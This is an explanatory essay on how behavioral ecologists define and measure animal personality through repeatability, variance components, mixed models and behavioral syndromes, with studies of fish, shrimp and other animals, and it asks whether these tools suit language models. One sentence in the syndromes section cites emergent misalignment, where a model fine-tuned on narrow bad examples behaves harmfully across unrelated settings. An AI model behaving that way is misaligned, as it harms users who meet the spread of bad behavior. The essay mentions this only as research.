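# Repeatability and behavioral syndromes: how behavioral ecology defines animal personality, and whether the definition suits language models

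## What behavioral ecologists mean by animal personality

Behavioral ecologists, the biologists who study how behavior serves survival and reproduction, use "animal personality" to mean differences in behavior between individuals that persist over time and across contexts. They have found such differences in mammals, birds, lizards, fish, mollusks, spiders and crabs. They rely on observed behavior because animals can't describe themselves.

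An experiment with three-spined sticklebacks, a small fish, shows what data on animal personality look like. Ioannou and Dall (2016), in *Individuals that are consistent in risk-taking benefit during collective foraging*, placed 36 sticklebacks, one at a time, in a darkened refuge at the base of a V-shaped tank and timed how long each took to come out. The times ranged from 5 to 773 seconds, with a median of 87. They repeated the test two to six days later, and the fish that had come out early mostly came out early again. Ranked by how quickly they emerged, the fish were in a fairly similar order in both tests. The rank correlation was 0.71, on a scale where 1 means the order was identical, 0 means the two orders were unrelated, and −1 means the order was completely reversed. Body length had no detectable link with how quickly a fish emerged.

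### Taking the definition apart

In *Integrating animal temperament within ecology and evolution*, Réale, Reader and colleagues (2007) treat personality and temperament as synonyms and define them as the phenomenon that "individual behavioural differences are consistent over time and/or across situations". The definition is operational, meaning that researchers can determine whether it applies by taking a set of measurements. It does not specify whether genes, early experience or something else produced the differences, and it makes no claim about what the animal feels.

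Because the definition starts from differences between individuals, the members of a population must differ in a behavior before any one of them can be said to have a personality. An animal's behavioral type is its average level of the behavior relative to the rest of its population. A fish that takes a minute on average to leave its refuge is therefore bold if most of the others take longer, but shy if most leave sooner.

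Researchers describe how much individuals differ using variance, which is the average of the squared distances from the mean. If three fish are each timed twice and the results are 20, 40, 80, 100, 140 and 160 seconds, the mean is 90 and the variance is 2,500, regardless of which fish produced which times. But the variance can be split into two parts, and the size of each part does depend on which fish produced which times. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

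| | Fish A | Fish B | Fish C | Variance among the three fish's averages | Variance within fish, around each one's own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fish | 20, 40 | 80, 100 | 140, 160 | 2,400 | 100 |
| Erratic fish | 20, 160 | 40, 140 | 80, 100 | 0 | 2,500 |

Nearly all the variance in the steady fish is among-individual variance, because A is quick, C is slow, and each stays close to its own average. The erratic fish all average 90 seconds, so all their variance is within-individual variance, and a behavioral ecologist would find no personality in them. Repeatability, the field's standard measure, is the share of total variance that lies among individuals.

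The definition requires consistency over time, so researchers must test each animal more than once. If the erratic fish had been tested only once, their times of 20, 40 and 80 seconds would have looked like a range from bold to shy. The definition does not specify how long the differences must last, and studies vary from days to months. The same animals can also be more consistent in one assay (a standardized test that elicits and scores a behavior) than in another. For male two-spotted gobies, another small fish, *Context Consistency and Seasonal Variation in Boldness of Male Two-Spotted Gobies* reports a correlation of 0.65 between two rounds of an emergence test and 0.80 between two rounds of an open-field test. A third measure, catch time, was less consistent. The first two readings correlated at 0.41, and the later two had no significant correlation with those or with each other.

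Because the definition says "and/or", a researcher can claim personality after repeating one assay under one set of conditions, without testing other contexts. *Boldness is not associated with dynamic performance capacity in hermit crabs* describes this usage, the narrowest in the literature, as significant differences among individuals' average behavior over repeated observations. Consistency across contexts is a further requirement, and animals often don't meet it. In *Shyness and boldness in pumpkinseed sunfish*, Coleman and Wilson (1998) objected to the common assumption that shyness and boldness are general traits, since a readiness to take risks that helps an animal against predators does not necessarily help it explore new places. In their sunfish, the differences were specific to the context. McDonald, Rands and colleagues (2016) found something similar within a single task in *Consensus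 and experience trump leadership, suppressing individual personality during social foraging*. Sticklebacks in shoals differed repeatably in how readily they left a refuge, but when the shoal then had to cross an open arena, the fish decided by consensus, which suppressed the individual differences.

In the influential review *Behavioral syndromes*, Sih, Bell and Johnson (2004) reserve the word "context" for kinds of activity, such as feeding, mating or defense against predators, and call a given set of conditions at one time a "situation". Others use "context" more broadly. McDonald and colleagues, for example, apply it to two stages of one foraging trip. In this broader sense, a context is the circumstances in which someone measures a behavior, such as whether a predator is present or whether the animal is alone.

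### Consistent does not mean unchanging

A bold animal need not behave boldly all the time. Réale and colleagues write that behavior may change with age and surroundings, so long as the differences between individuals are largely maintained. In an example from Sih and colleagues, every animal in a population may become more or less aggressive as conditions change, while some remain more aggressive than others throughout. If the smell of a predator made each of the three steady fish wait 100 seconds longer, all of them would have changed their behavior a good deal, but A would still come out first and C last.

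Plasticity is a change in an individual's behavior in response to a change in its context, and it coexists with personality in animals. *Comparing the strength of behavioural plasticity and consistency across situations* (2008) compared the two in European hermit crabs by measuring how long their startle responses lasted in the field and in the laboratory. The statistical effects for consistency were larger than those for plasticity.

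In *Personality, plasticity and predictability in sticklebacks*, Jolles, Briggs and colleagues (2019) tested 80 wild-caught fish repeatedly over ten weeks. According to the notes to their published data, the boldness score was the proportion of time a fish spent out of cover, and the fish were tested in random order. Shy fish spent increasing amounts of time in the open over the weeks, while bold fish changed little. After a four-week break from testing, the average returned to its starting level, and the shyer fish again changed most. Although the gap between shy and bold fish changed over time, the statistical model still detected consistent differences between individuals in boldness. It also detected differences in how much each fish changed and in how erratic it was, which a single average per fish would not have shown.

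### From noise to subject

Behavioral ecologists long paid little attention to animal personality. They usually asked which behavior would serve an animal best in a given situation and, according to Sih and colleagues, typically treated behavior as almost infinitely plastic, so that any individual could produce the best response anywhere. On that assumption, the average matters because selection should have pushed it toward the optimum, and individual variation around it is noise. Hertel, Niemelä and colleagues (2020) observe in *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data in the wild* that ecologists who track wild animals often still treat unexplained variation around the mean as noise. Hertel and colleagues found stable differences between individuals within this variation in tracking data from 35 African elephants.

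Felicity Huntingford's 1976 stickleback experiments were among the early exceptions. The broader shift began in 1994, when David Sloan Wilson and colleagues published a paper on shyness and boldness in humans and other animals that treated individual differences in these traits as something natural selection might maintain. Over the next fifteen years, the annual number of publications on animal personality rose about tenfold.

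Sih and colleagues then argued that behaviors come in correlated groups, which they called behavioral syndromes, so a tendency that serves an animal well in one context may harm it in another. They cite a fishing spider in which some females apparently attack every male that courts them, and so never mate. This makes no sense as mating behavior, but the researchers who documented it suggested that selection had favored voracious feeding in young females, who are short of food, and that the voracity carried over into adulthood. The hypothesis concerns one species, but it shows why syndromes mattered to people who had been studying mating and feeding separately, since the explanation for a behavior might lie outside the context in which they observed it.

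The contribution of Réale and colleagues was mostly one of order. Different authors had given one trait several names and several traits one name, and many older definitions referred to inner dispositions or emotions that nobody could measure directly. Réale and colleagues thought that these "unobservables" had kept ecologists away, and pointed out that no one demands anything of the kind when defining an animal's body shape or life history. They proposed five categories of trait, and these have become the field's common vocabulary:

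- boldness, or its opposite, shyness: the reaction to a risky situation that is not a new one
- exploration, or its opposite, avoidance: the reaction to unfamiliar surroundings or objects
- activity: how much the animal moves about
- sociability: how it responds to the company of its own kind
- aggressiveness: how readily it attacks others

In practice, a single test can measure more than one of the scheme's categories. A stickleback that emerges into an open tank for the first time faces both risk and novelty, so under the scheme's definitions its score mixes boldness with exploration. Jolles and colleagues describe their test as one of the tendency to explore an open arena, "generally termed 'boldness'". The names can also mislead, because boldness suggests confidence in everyday speech, and a repeatable delay in leaving a refuge is not evidence of confidence. Hertel and colleagues avoid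 the problem by dropping the categories. In their approach, any behavior, including distance walked per day, can show personality if individuals differ in their averages over repeated measurements.

### One vocabulary, several meanings

Researchers who study animal personality do not agree on what their central terms mean. In *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research*, Sánchez-Tójar, Moiron and Niemelä surveyed 430 researchers in January and February 2020, most of whom had published on the subject, and offered them five definitions of animal personality from highly cited articles. The most popular definition, consistent differences between individuals across time and/or contexts, got 43.5 percent, and none of the others got more than 17.7 percent.

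Respondents disagreed more about what personality means biologically. For 46.7 percent, it meant that individuals differ in their average behavior. Another 38.6 percent thought it also meant that individuals have limited plasticity, so that each animal can express only part of the range of behavior. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues point out that individuals can differ on average without limited plasticity. For example, one fish might leave its refuge quickly nine times in ten and slowly once, while another does the reverse. Both fish cover the whole range, but their averages are far apart.

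Survey respondents also disagreed about repeatability, which 43.3 percent took to express differences among individuals, 16.5 percent plasticity, and 21.6 percent both. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues also reviewed 88 articles, published from 2015 to 2019, that had estimated repeatability. Of the 84 with a clear interpretation, only 4 presented it purely as differences among individuals, while 59 presented it as reflecting variation both among and within them. Part of the gap between the survey answers and the published articles may come from the coding, because the reviewers counted the stock phrase "consistent individual differences" as referring to both levels. They report that counting it the other way did not change their conclusions much.

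"Consistency" is probably the most confusing term. Réale and colleagues' definition applies it to the differences between animals. Ioannou and Dall instead gave each fish a consistency score, based on the gap between its two emergence times, and found that the score was unrelated to how bold the fish was. How steady one individual is is worth measuring, but "predictability" is a more exact word for it.

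The confusion affects how researchers measure personality. Of the researchers in the survey who had published on animal personality, 31 percent said that they had used single measurements per individual, which cannot show whether a fish is consistently bold or was just bold on the day it was measured. And 27 percent of the respondents thought a single measurement acceptable if the behavior is known to be repeatable. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues answer that this would hold only if the repeatability were exactly 1, meaning that no individual ever varied. They recommend that authors state whether they mean variation among individuals or within them. This is a good rule for animal studies, and it is even more useful for studies of other subjects, such as language models.

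### Language models, and the trouble with asking them

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of each word or word fragment that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts step by step. A fixed set of trained weights is called a checkpoint, and ordinary conversation with the model does not change it.

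The prompt is the text that someone gives the model. A company that offers a model to the public usually places a system prompt before the user's text, with instructions about the model's role and manner. The program typically produces an answer by picking the next word at random according to the computed probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. This is called sampling, and it is why one checkpoint can give different answers to the same prompt. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the weights and so produces a new checkpoint.

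Repeated measurements and new contexts are easier to get with language models than with fish, because a researcher can repeat a prompt a thousand times, or change the prompt and keep the checkpoint. It is much less obvious what should correspond to the individual fish.

Many researchers have given language models personality questionnaires written for people, but they dispute whether the answers measure anything. A model trained on human writing can describe itself plausibly even if it doesn't behave that way in other tasks, and its answers may change with the wording of the questions. Behavioral ecologists can't ask animals to describe themselves, so their definition of personality doesn't rely on self-reports. The question is whether that definition suits language models better than questionnaires do, and how much of it still makes sense when applied to something that isn't an animal.

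## Repeatability: how much of the variation lies among individuals

Repeatability, or R, is the among-individual variance in a behavior divided by the total variance:

R = V_among / (V_among + V_within)

Repeatability, R, is V_among / (V_among + V_within), where V_among is the variance among individuals and V_within is the variance within individuals. If all individuals have the same average, R is 0. If they differ and each gets the same score every time it is tested, R is 1. In a population of fish where V_among is 3 and V_within is 5, R is 3/8, or 0.375, which is close to the average that researchers find in animals.

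An R of 0.375 also means that the scores from two tests of the same fish should correlate at about 0.375, provided nothing else changes between the tests. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, and two of these fish are picked at random and tested once each, the fish with the higher average will get the higher score about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Using repeatability to study physiological and behavioural traits* (Biro and Stamps, 2015) points out that many studies describe an R of 0.4 as "substantial", although it can be very hard to tell individuals apart in a sample with that value.

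Every score contains both the animal's average and that day's departure from it, and R measures only how much each contributes to the differences between scores. R is easy to misread as a probability. In *Chiroptera Personality*, a guide to personality research on bats, Schabacker and Knörnschild (2026) make this mistake when they put the chance that an observation reflects an animal's repeatable component at about 40 percent for an R of 0.4.

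### Estimating the two variances

Researchers can't observe an animal's true average, only its average over a few tests. The three steady fish in the earlier example took 20 and 40, 80 and 100, and 140 and 160 seconds to leave their refuge, so their observed averages were 30, 90 and 150 seconds. Averages of two tests would differ somewhat by chance even if the fish were identical, so the variance among observed averages overstates V_among. Researchers correct for this by subtracting V_within divided by the number of tests per fish. They also divide by one less than the number of values when they estimate a variance from a sample, which makes the figures here larger than those in the earlier table. For the steady fish, the observed averages have a variance of 3,600 and V_within is 200. V_among is therefore 3,600 − 200/2 = 3,500, and R is 3,500/3,700, or 0.95.

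The erratic fish all averaged 90 seconds, so the subtraction gives −2,500 for them. A true variance can't be negative, but an estimate can be when the averages are closer together than chance would usually put them. This is why some published estimates of R fall below zero.

Most researchers now estimate both variances with a mixed model. The simplest one for repeatability is

y_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij

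Here y_ij is the score of individual i in test j, and μ is the population average. a_i is the distance between individual i's own average and μ, and e_ij is the distance between this score and the individual's average. Statisticians call a_i a random intercept. It's an intercept because it shifts all of an individual's expected scores by the same amount, and random because the model treats the individuals as draws from a bell curve with variance V_among. The e_ij are treated as draws from a second bell curve, with variance V_within. Software finds the two variances that best fit the observed scores, and R is calculated from them. If every animal has had the same number of tests, the usual fitting method gives the same answer as the subtraction, except that it normally gives zero where the subtraction would give a negative number. Unlike the simplest version of the subtraction, it also works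 when some animals missed a test, and researchers can include other influences on the scores.

Rickward, Santostefano and Wilson (2024), in *Among‐individual behavioural variation in the ornamental red cherry shrimp, Neocaridina heteropoda*, used such models. They planned to test 48 shrimp three times in an open tank and three times in a tank with food and a shelter, with trials at least 48 hours apart. Some shrimp died and the researchers replaced some of them, so the final data covered 273 trials on 53 animals. Each model had a random intercept for the individual. It also had fixed effects, which shift the expected score by the same amount for every animal in the same conditions. These were the time of day, the repeat number, which of two test tanks the shrimp was in, and its place in the testing order since the last water change. Most of the behaviors had moderate to high repeatability.

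Rickward and colleagues also measured the shrimp's size after each trial. Mass had a repeatability of 0.77 and length only 0.58. A shrimp's real size should change little in five weeks, so they inferred that they had weighed the animals more accurately than they had measured their length. Measurement error also lowers the repeatability of behavior. According to *Repeatability for Gaussian and non‐Gaussian data* (2010), the part of the variation that isn't repeatable is the sum of measurement error and the subjects' flexibility. A low R may therefore mean that the animals changed their behavior, or that the assay measured it badly.

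### One number for a whole population

If V_among in the first population were 1 rather than 3, and V_within were still 5, R would fall from 0.375 to 0.17. Each fish would be as steady as before, but the fish would be more alike. R therefore describes a population, not a single fish.

The choice of sample matters for the same reason. Schabacker and Knörnschild warn that boldness affects an animal's chances of capture. If a trap catches mostly bold animals, the sample will have a smaller V_among than the wild population, and usually a lower R. For language models, R would also depend on which models a researcher compared and, before that, on what the researcher counted as one individual.

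R also doesn't show whether some animals behave more steadily than others. The basic model uses a single V_within for all the animals, but Mitchell, Beckmann and Biro (2021), in *Understanding the unexplained*, report that recent studies have found that some individuals vary more than others around their own averages. The sticklebacks that Jolles and colleagues tested over ten weeks also differed in this way. A population with an R of 0.375 may consist of fish that are all moderately steady, or of some very steady fish and some very erratic ones.

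### What averaging several tests does

A researcher who wants to know how bold a particular fish is can test it several times and take the average. Averaging n tests leaves V_among as it was and divides V_within by n. The repeatability of the averages is then V_among / (V_among + V_within/n), which is the same as

nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula. With an R of 0.375, it gives a repeatability of 0.55 for averages of two tests and 0.71 for averages of four. Averages of four tests would put two randomly chosen fish in the right order about 82 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for single tests. The formula holds only if a fish's departures from its average are independent of each other, so four tests in one afternoon, when the fish is hungry, measure its average less accurately than four tests on different days.

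More tests make each animal's average more reliable, but they don't make the behavior more repeatable. In their large meta-analysis *The repeatability of behaviour*, Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009) found no relationship between a study's R and the number of times it tested each animal. They advise researchers who only want to estimate R to test more animals on fewer occasions. Schabacker and Knörnschild suggest testing at least 40 animals, and preferably 60 to 100, two or three times each. Biro and Stamps are more worried about too few tests per animal, because two tests give little information about how each animal changes over time.

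### Raw and adjusted repeatability

Suppose the smell of a predator again makes each of the three steady fish wait 100 seconds longer, but this time only in the second test. Their times are now 20 and 140, 80 and 200, and 140 and 260 seconds. The fish are in the same order and as far apart as before. But each fish's two times now differ by 120 seconds, so V_within is 7,200, V_among is 3,600 − 7,200/2 = 0, and R drops from 0.95 to 0.

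This is the raw repeatability, which Biro and Stamps call "agreement" repeatability because it depends on whether an animal's scores agree in absolute terms. A model with a fixed effect for the test would estimate and remove the shift that all the fish share. Repeatability calculated after that is called adjusted repeatability, and in this artificially neat example it is 1. Both figures are correct. The raw figure is low because a fish's first time would be a poor guide to its second, while the adjusted figure is high because the differences between the fish have persisted, as the definition of personality requires.

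Biro and Stamps reviewed 41 studies from 2011 to 2014 that used repeatability to draw conclusions about consistency over time. Only 39 percent tested whether the animals' average behavior changed during the study, and only 15 percent tested whether some individuals changed more than others. When some individuals change more than others, no single R is adequate, because the differences between individuals grow or shrink over time, as they can across contexts.

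Some researchers leave such influences out of the model to get a conservative estimate. Biro and Stamps object that this necessarily underestimates R. It does for influences that vary from test to test, such as the smell of the predator, but leaving out a lasting difference between animals raises R. If males are bolder than females, and that accounts for 1 of the 3 units of V_among in the first example, then adjusting for sex lowers R from 3/8 to 2/7, or 0.29. Whether a researcher should adjust depends on the question. Sex is part of what makes one fish lastingly different from another, but someone looking for differences that sex doesn't explain will want to adjust for it. The software that *rptR* introduces can also add the variance explained by fixed effects back into the denominator, so that R is a share of all the variation.

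Lasting differences in conditions are more troublesome. Suppose each fish lives and is tested in its own tank, some tanks are warmer than others, and warm water makes fish more active. Temperature then raises or lowers all of a fish's scores together, so its effect looks like a difference between the fish themselves. If it adds 2 units of among-individual variance to the first example, R rises from 3/8 to 5/10, although the fish differ no more than before. Researchers can deal with this by moving the fish between tanks or by recording the temperature and adding it to the model. If they do neither, no later analysis can separate the effect of the fish from the effect of its tank. Rickward and colleagues kept their shrimp on a shared water supply and randomly assigned them to one of the two test tanks before each trial.

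Hunger, hormones and the weather can have the same effect for a few days or weeks. An animal is in a similar state when tests are close together, so its scores are more alike than they would be if the tests were further apart. Suppose that, of the 3 units of V_among, 2 come from differences that last for years and 1 from differences that fade within a month. Tests a day apart would give a short-term repeatability of 3/8, or 0.375, while tests a year apart would give a long-term repeatability of 2/8, or 0.25. Schabacker and Knörnschild recommend leaving as much time as possible between tests, but they expect personality to change over very long periods and at critical stages of development. A study should therefore report the interval between tests along with R.

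### What the 2009 meta-analysis found

In July 2008, Bell and colleagues searched for published estimates of repeatability, leaving out domesticated and zoo animals and studies of physiology or body shape. They found 759 estimates from 114 studies of 98 species. Most studies tested each animal twice, though the number of tests went as high as 60, and sample sizes ranged from 5 to 1,318 animals. When more precise estimates were given more weight, the mean R was 0.37, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.38. That interval is probably too narrow, because many studies contributed several estimates from the same animals. But a somewhat wider interval would still support the general result that individuals differ consistently in their behavior.

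Repeatability varied widely between types of behavior. Mating behavior, habitat selection and aggression were the most repeatable, and migration, mate preference and activity the least. Bell and colleagues suggest that mate preference may be less repeatable because females refine their preferences after the first test, when they know more about the available males. Females had a higher mean repeatability than males when mate preference was excluded (0.47 against 0.40), but a lower one when it was included, because nearly all the mate preference estimates came from females.

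Of the 759 estimates, 475 were for courtship and mate preference. Only 115 were for the classes of behavior closest to the five traits in Réale and colleagues' scheme, including 7 for exploration and 34 for responses to predators and other risks. So the 0.37 that researchers often cite as the repeatability of animal personality comes mostly from estimates of how animals court and choose mates.

Bell and colleagues found that behavior was more repeatable in the field than in the laboratory in every subset of the data they examined. They had expected the reverse, since changing conditions in the wild should make each animal's behavior vary more. They suggest that a varied environment may let individuals settle into different niches, which would increase V_among. Lasting differences in conditions also inflate R by increasing V_among. For example, a bird that spends the whole season on a dangerous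 territory may behave cautiously in every test because of the territory. The result is therefore weak evidence that wild animals have more personality than captive ones.

The effect of the time between tests depended on two large studies. With all the data included, repeatability was about the same whether the tests were less or more than a year apart. But the average study had 39 animals, while one study of courtship in fruit flies had 972 and one of habitat choice in kestrels had 1,318, so these two counted heavily in the result. The flies had low repeatability over a short interval, and the kestrels had high repeatability (0.58) across years. When Bell and colleagues removed both studies, repeatability was clearly higher over the shorter intervals. This fits the expectation that differences among individuals fade with time, but a one-year cutoff is crude because a cricket lives for a few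 weeks and an elephant seal for many years.

Bell and colleagues found no sign that journals had favored high estimates. They did suspect a bias in the choice of behaviors, because many researchers had measured repeatability as a first step toward studying a behavior's genetics and may have picked behaviors they already believed to be heritable.

In their meta-analysis, Bell and colleagues measured consistency over time and left consistency across contexts for future work. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018) later examined both for learning and other cognitive abilities. It drew on 44 studies of 25 species, and compared animals' performance on the same task at different times and on different tasks meant to measure the same ability. Performance was repeatable in both comparisons, but the mean estimates were only 0.15 to 0.28. The estimates also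 varied with the measure of performance and with whether the results had been published, which is a reason to treat the averages with some caution. For physiological traits such as metabolic rate, the reviews that Biro and Stamps cite put mean repeatability at 0.4 or less, similar to the mean for behavior. In most of this work, more of the variation lies within individuals than among them.

### A ratio, or the variances themselves?

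R depends on both the variance among individuals and the variance within them, so you can't tell from a change in R which of them changed. Rickward and colleagues mention a study in which insecticide lowered the repeatability of spiders' behavior. The spiders could have become more alike, or each one could have become more erratic, which would be very different effects. Two populations can also have the same R but different variances. R is 0.375 when the variance is 3 among individuals and 5 within them, and also when it is 30 among and 50 within, although individuals in the second population differ much more from each other.

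Dochtermann and Royauté, in *The mean matters*, call for going beyond repeatability when interpreting behavioral variation. Reporting V_among and V_within separately helps, but variances depend on the scale of measurement. If V_among is 3, fish typically differ from the average by about 1.7 seconds. That is a large difference if the average fish takes 10 seconds to emerge, but a very small one if it takes 100. Dividing the square root of V_among by the population's mean gives 17 percent in the first case and 1.7 percent in the second, so the two can be compared. This works for seconds or centimeters, where zero means none, but not for a rating from 1 to 5.

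R is still the right measure for judging how far to trust a single test as a guide to an individual, because that depends on how large the differences between animals are relative to the noise. The variances are more informative for comparing populations or finding out what a treatment did. Readers can calculate R from the two variances but can't recover the variances from R, so there is little excuse for reporting R alone. Schabacker and Knörnschild ask for both variances along with R, and for a confidence interval.

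### Does "personality" add anything to "repeatable"?

Beekman and Jordan (2017), in *Does the field of animal personality provide any new insights*, argued that behavioral ecologists should abandon the term "animal personality". Genetics, life-history theory and other established fields already studied why individuals differ, they wrote, and usually did it better. They credited personality research with spreading better statistical methods, but thought these didn't require a new vocabulary. In their view, "boldness" appeals to journalists more than "distance travelled", which is what researchers measure.

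Their best example is the honeybee. Queens and workers behave differently, consistently and in many contexts, so they satisfy the definition of personality. But it would be absurd to explain the difference by personality, because biologists know it comes from what the larvae eat. Male white-throated sparrows with white crown stripes are more aggressive than those with tan stripes and care less for their young. This difference comes from a cluster of linked genes and from how each type of male pairs with females, so calling the white males bold and the tan males shy would not explain it.

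Bell (2017), in *There is no special sauce*, replied that the term "personality" doesn't imply any hidden mental process, since researchers only measure the same individuals repeatedly and divide up the variance. To her, the interesting question is why the differences persist, since natural selection usually removes heritable variation that affects survival and reproduction. Bell conceded that the word causes trouble, as when some papers claim that "personality" affects mating success but have shown only that boldness correlates with it.

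Andrew Sih, the lead author of the 2004 review of behavioral syndromes, defended the field by pointing to how it had changed research practice. In *Insights for behavioral ecology from behavioral syndromes* (2017), he described a typical older experiment that compared six groups of ten fish exposed to signs of a predator with six other groups that weren't. Using different fish for each treatment was good statistical practice, but it meant researchers couldn't find out whether the same fish were bold in both. Another reply, *Animal personalities*, supported the critics, and its subtitle called the concept "an empty placeholder feigning understanding".

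The field has a null hypothesis, that V_among is zero, and researchers can test it by shuffling the animals' identities among the scores many times and checking how often chance produces an R as high as the real one. Beekman and Jordan therefore made a technical error when they claimed that the field has no null hypothesis because it sets no minimum R below which animals lack personality. A weaker version of their criticism is more convincing. If any R above zero counts, a large enough study will find personality in almost any population, so the finding alone is not very informative. Biro and Stamps had already said much the same, and urged researchers to focus on estimating R well rather than showing that it isn't zero.

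The honeybee example is also a weaker objection to repeatability than to the word "personality". A researcher can adjust for caste and test whether workers still differ consistently from one another, and Sih considered such differences within types understudied. But the example does show that a high R does not identify its cause, whether or not it is called personality. For a single behavior in a single context, "personality" adds only associations from human psychology to "repeatable", and "repeatable time to leave a refuge" is more exact. The word "personality" is useful only when it refers to something broader, such as a correlation between leaving a refuge quickly and attacking rivals, which the repeatability of a single behavior cannot establish.

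## Behavioral syndromes: correlations among individuals and within them

A behavioral syndrome is a correlation among individuals between their average levels of two or more behaviors, or of one behavior in two contexts. If the fish that leave a refuge soonest on average also tend to attack rivals most often, the population has a syndrome of boldness and aggression, as some populations of sticklebacks do. Emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples behaves harmfully in many unrelated settings, may be another example. Like repeatability, a syndrome is a property of a population, so observing one fish that is both bold and aggressive isn't enough to show that the two behaviors are correlated.

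The easiest way to look for a syndrome is to test each animal once for each behavior and correlate the scores. This gives the raw correlation, which biologists call the "phenotypic correlation." It can differ from the syndrome because the animals' daily departures from their averages can also be correlated. Suppose a fish averages 10 minutes in the open and 6 attacks on a rival, but one day it spends 12 minutes in the open and attacks only 4 times. That day it is bolder and less aggressive than usual. If most fish have many such days, the within-individual correlation is negative, whether or not the bolder fish are more aggressive on average.

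### How the two correlations combine

The raw correlation is a weighted sum of the other two:

r_P = r_among × √(R1 × R2) + r_within × √((1 − R1) × (1 − R2))

Here r_P is the raw correlation between the two behaviors, and R1 and R2 are their repeatabilities. r_among is the correlation between individuals' averages for the two behaviors, which is the syndrome. r_within is the correlation between an individual's deviations from those two averages on the same occasion.

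The formula follows from the properties of covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation. If the departures are unrelated to the averages, the covariance of the scores is the sum of the covariances of the averages and of the departures. The square roots appear because R is a share of variance, and a standard deviation is the square root of a variance.

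When both repeatabilities are 0.4, close to the average for animals, the formula becomes 0.4 × r_among + 0.6 × r_within, so the within-individual correlation has more weight than the among-individual correlation (the syndrome). Two invented cases show how misleading the raw correlation can be.

| | r_among | r_within | Raw correlation, one test of each behavior | Correlation between averages of four tests |
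|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden syndrome | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| False syndrome | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

In the hidden case, the syndrome contributes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the departures contribute 0.6 × −0.4 = −0.24, so the raw correlation is zero despite a strong syndrome. In the false case, the syndrome contributes nothing and the departures contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so a researcher would infer a moderate syndrome from the raw correlation when the population has none.

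Averaging several tests helps because it raises the repeatability of the scores. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a repeatability of 0.73 for averages of four tests, so the syndrome has a weight of 0.73 and the departures 0.27. Even after four tests of each behavior, the hidden syndrome looks about half as strong as it is, and the false one hasn't quite disappeared.

Raw correlations from real data can be interpreted in the same two ways. *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* (Wuerz and Krüger, 2015) cites a meta-analysis that found an average raw correlation of 0.26 between behavioral traits. With repeatabilities of 0.4, that figure could come from an r_among of 0.66 if the departures were uncorrelated, or from an r_within of 0.44 with no syndrome.

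### What produces each correlation

Anything that affects both behaviors and lasts as long as the study contributes to r_among. Hertel and colleagues list genes and the conditions an animal developed in as examples, and contrast them with reversible influences such as hunger. Lasting differences in conditions can also contribute to r_among, just as they can raise repeatability. A strong r_among therefore does not prove that the two behaviors share genes.

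Temporary influences contribute to r_within. A fish may leave cover sooner and fight harder over food when it is hungry than after it has eaten, which makes r_within positive. Limited time can make it negative, because a bird that spends most of the morning feeding has little time left to chase rivals. Measurement error can also contribute. If one observer scores both behaviors on the same day and happens to score generously, both scores go up.

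The two kinds of influence can work in opposite directions. In *The behaviour–performance continuum*, Careau, Agnani and colleagues (2025) describe a study of decathletes and heptathletes in which athletes who were better at throwing, jumping or running tended to be worse at another of the three. Within each athlete, though, results in the different events rose and fell together, since a gain in condition helps with all of them. Wild white-footed mice showed a similar pattern. The mice with the strongest grip were slower sprinters on average, but an individual mouse tended to be stronger and faster on the same occasions. The same formula applies to these measures of physical performance as to personality, and a raw correlation could easily have missed both trade-offs.

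The length of a study affects both correlations, as it does repeatability. If a parasite makes a fish sluggish and timid for a month, the infection contributes to r_among in a week-long study but mostly to r_within in a two-year study.

### Separating them with a bivariate mixed model

A bivariate mixed model is the basic repeatability model written twice, once for each behavior:

y1_ij = μ1 + a1_i + e1_ij

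y2_ij = μ2 + a2_i + e2_ij

As before, the a terms describe the individuals' averages and the e terms their departures in each test. In this model, a1 and a2 can also be correlated across individuals, and e1 and e2 across occasions. Software estimates two variances and a covariance for the averages, and the same three quantities for the departures. Dividing each covariance by the product of the two matching standard deviations gives r_among and r_within. *Quantifying individual variation in behaviour* (Dingemanse and Dochtermann, 2013) introduced behavioral ecologists to mixed models for studying variation at both levels.

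The model can separate the two correlations because an animal's average stays the same from test to test while its departures from that average change. If fish that are bolder on average are also more aggressive on average, a fish's boldness on Monday helps predict its aggression on Friday, even after Monday's hunger has passed. If hunger is the only link between the behaviors, Monday's boldness will predict Monday's aggression but not Friday's.

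A simpler design is to test the two behaviors far enough apart in time that no passing influence affects both. r_within then drops out of the formula, and dividing the raw correlation by √(R1 × R2) gives r_among. For example, a raw correlation of 0.24 implies an r_among of 0.6 if both repeatabilities are 0.4. Psychologists call this a correction for attenuation. It still requires repeated tests of each behavior to estimate R1 and R2.

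Estimating r_among well takes a lot of data. In *Behavioural syndromes, syndrome deviation and the within- and between-individual components*, Garamszegi and Herczeg (2012) simulated animals with repeatabilities of 0.5, an r_among of 0.5 and an r_within of 0.1, which give a raw correlation of 0.3. They also simulated the reverse, with an r_among of 0.1 and an r_within of 0.5, and generated 1,000 data sets for each combination of settings. With 30 animals and three tests of each behavior, a realistic size for a study, the estimates of r_among overlapped so much with the raw correlations that the model offered little improvement. The estimates came close to the true values only with 300 animals and 30 tests, or 9,000 measurements of each behavior.

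These results probably understate how well the bivariate model performs, because Garamszegi and Herczeg used a different model. Their main analysis treated one behavior as a predictor of the other and compared animals by their observed averages. Unlike a bivariate model, it did not allow for the part of the daily departures that remains in those averages. In their first scenario, averages of three tests would therefore correlate at 0.40 rather than 0.50, however many animals a researcher tested.

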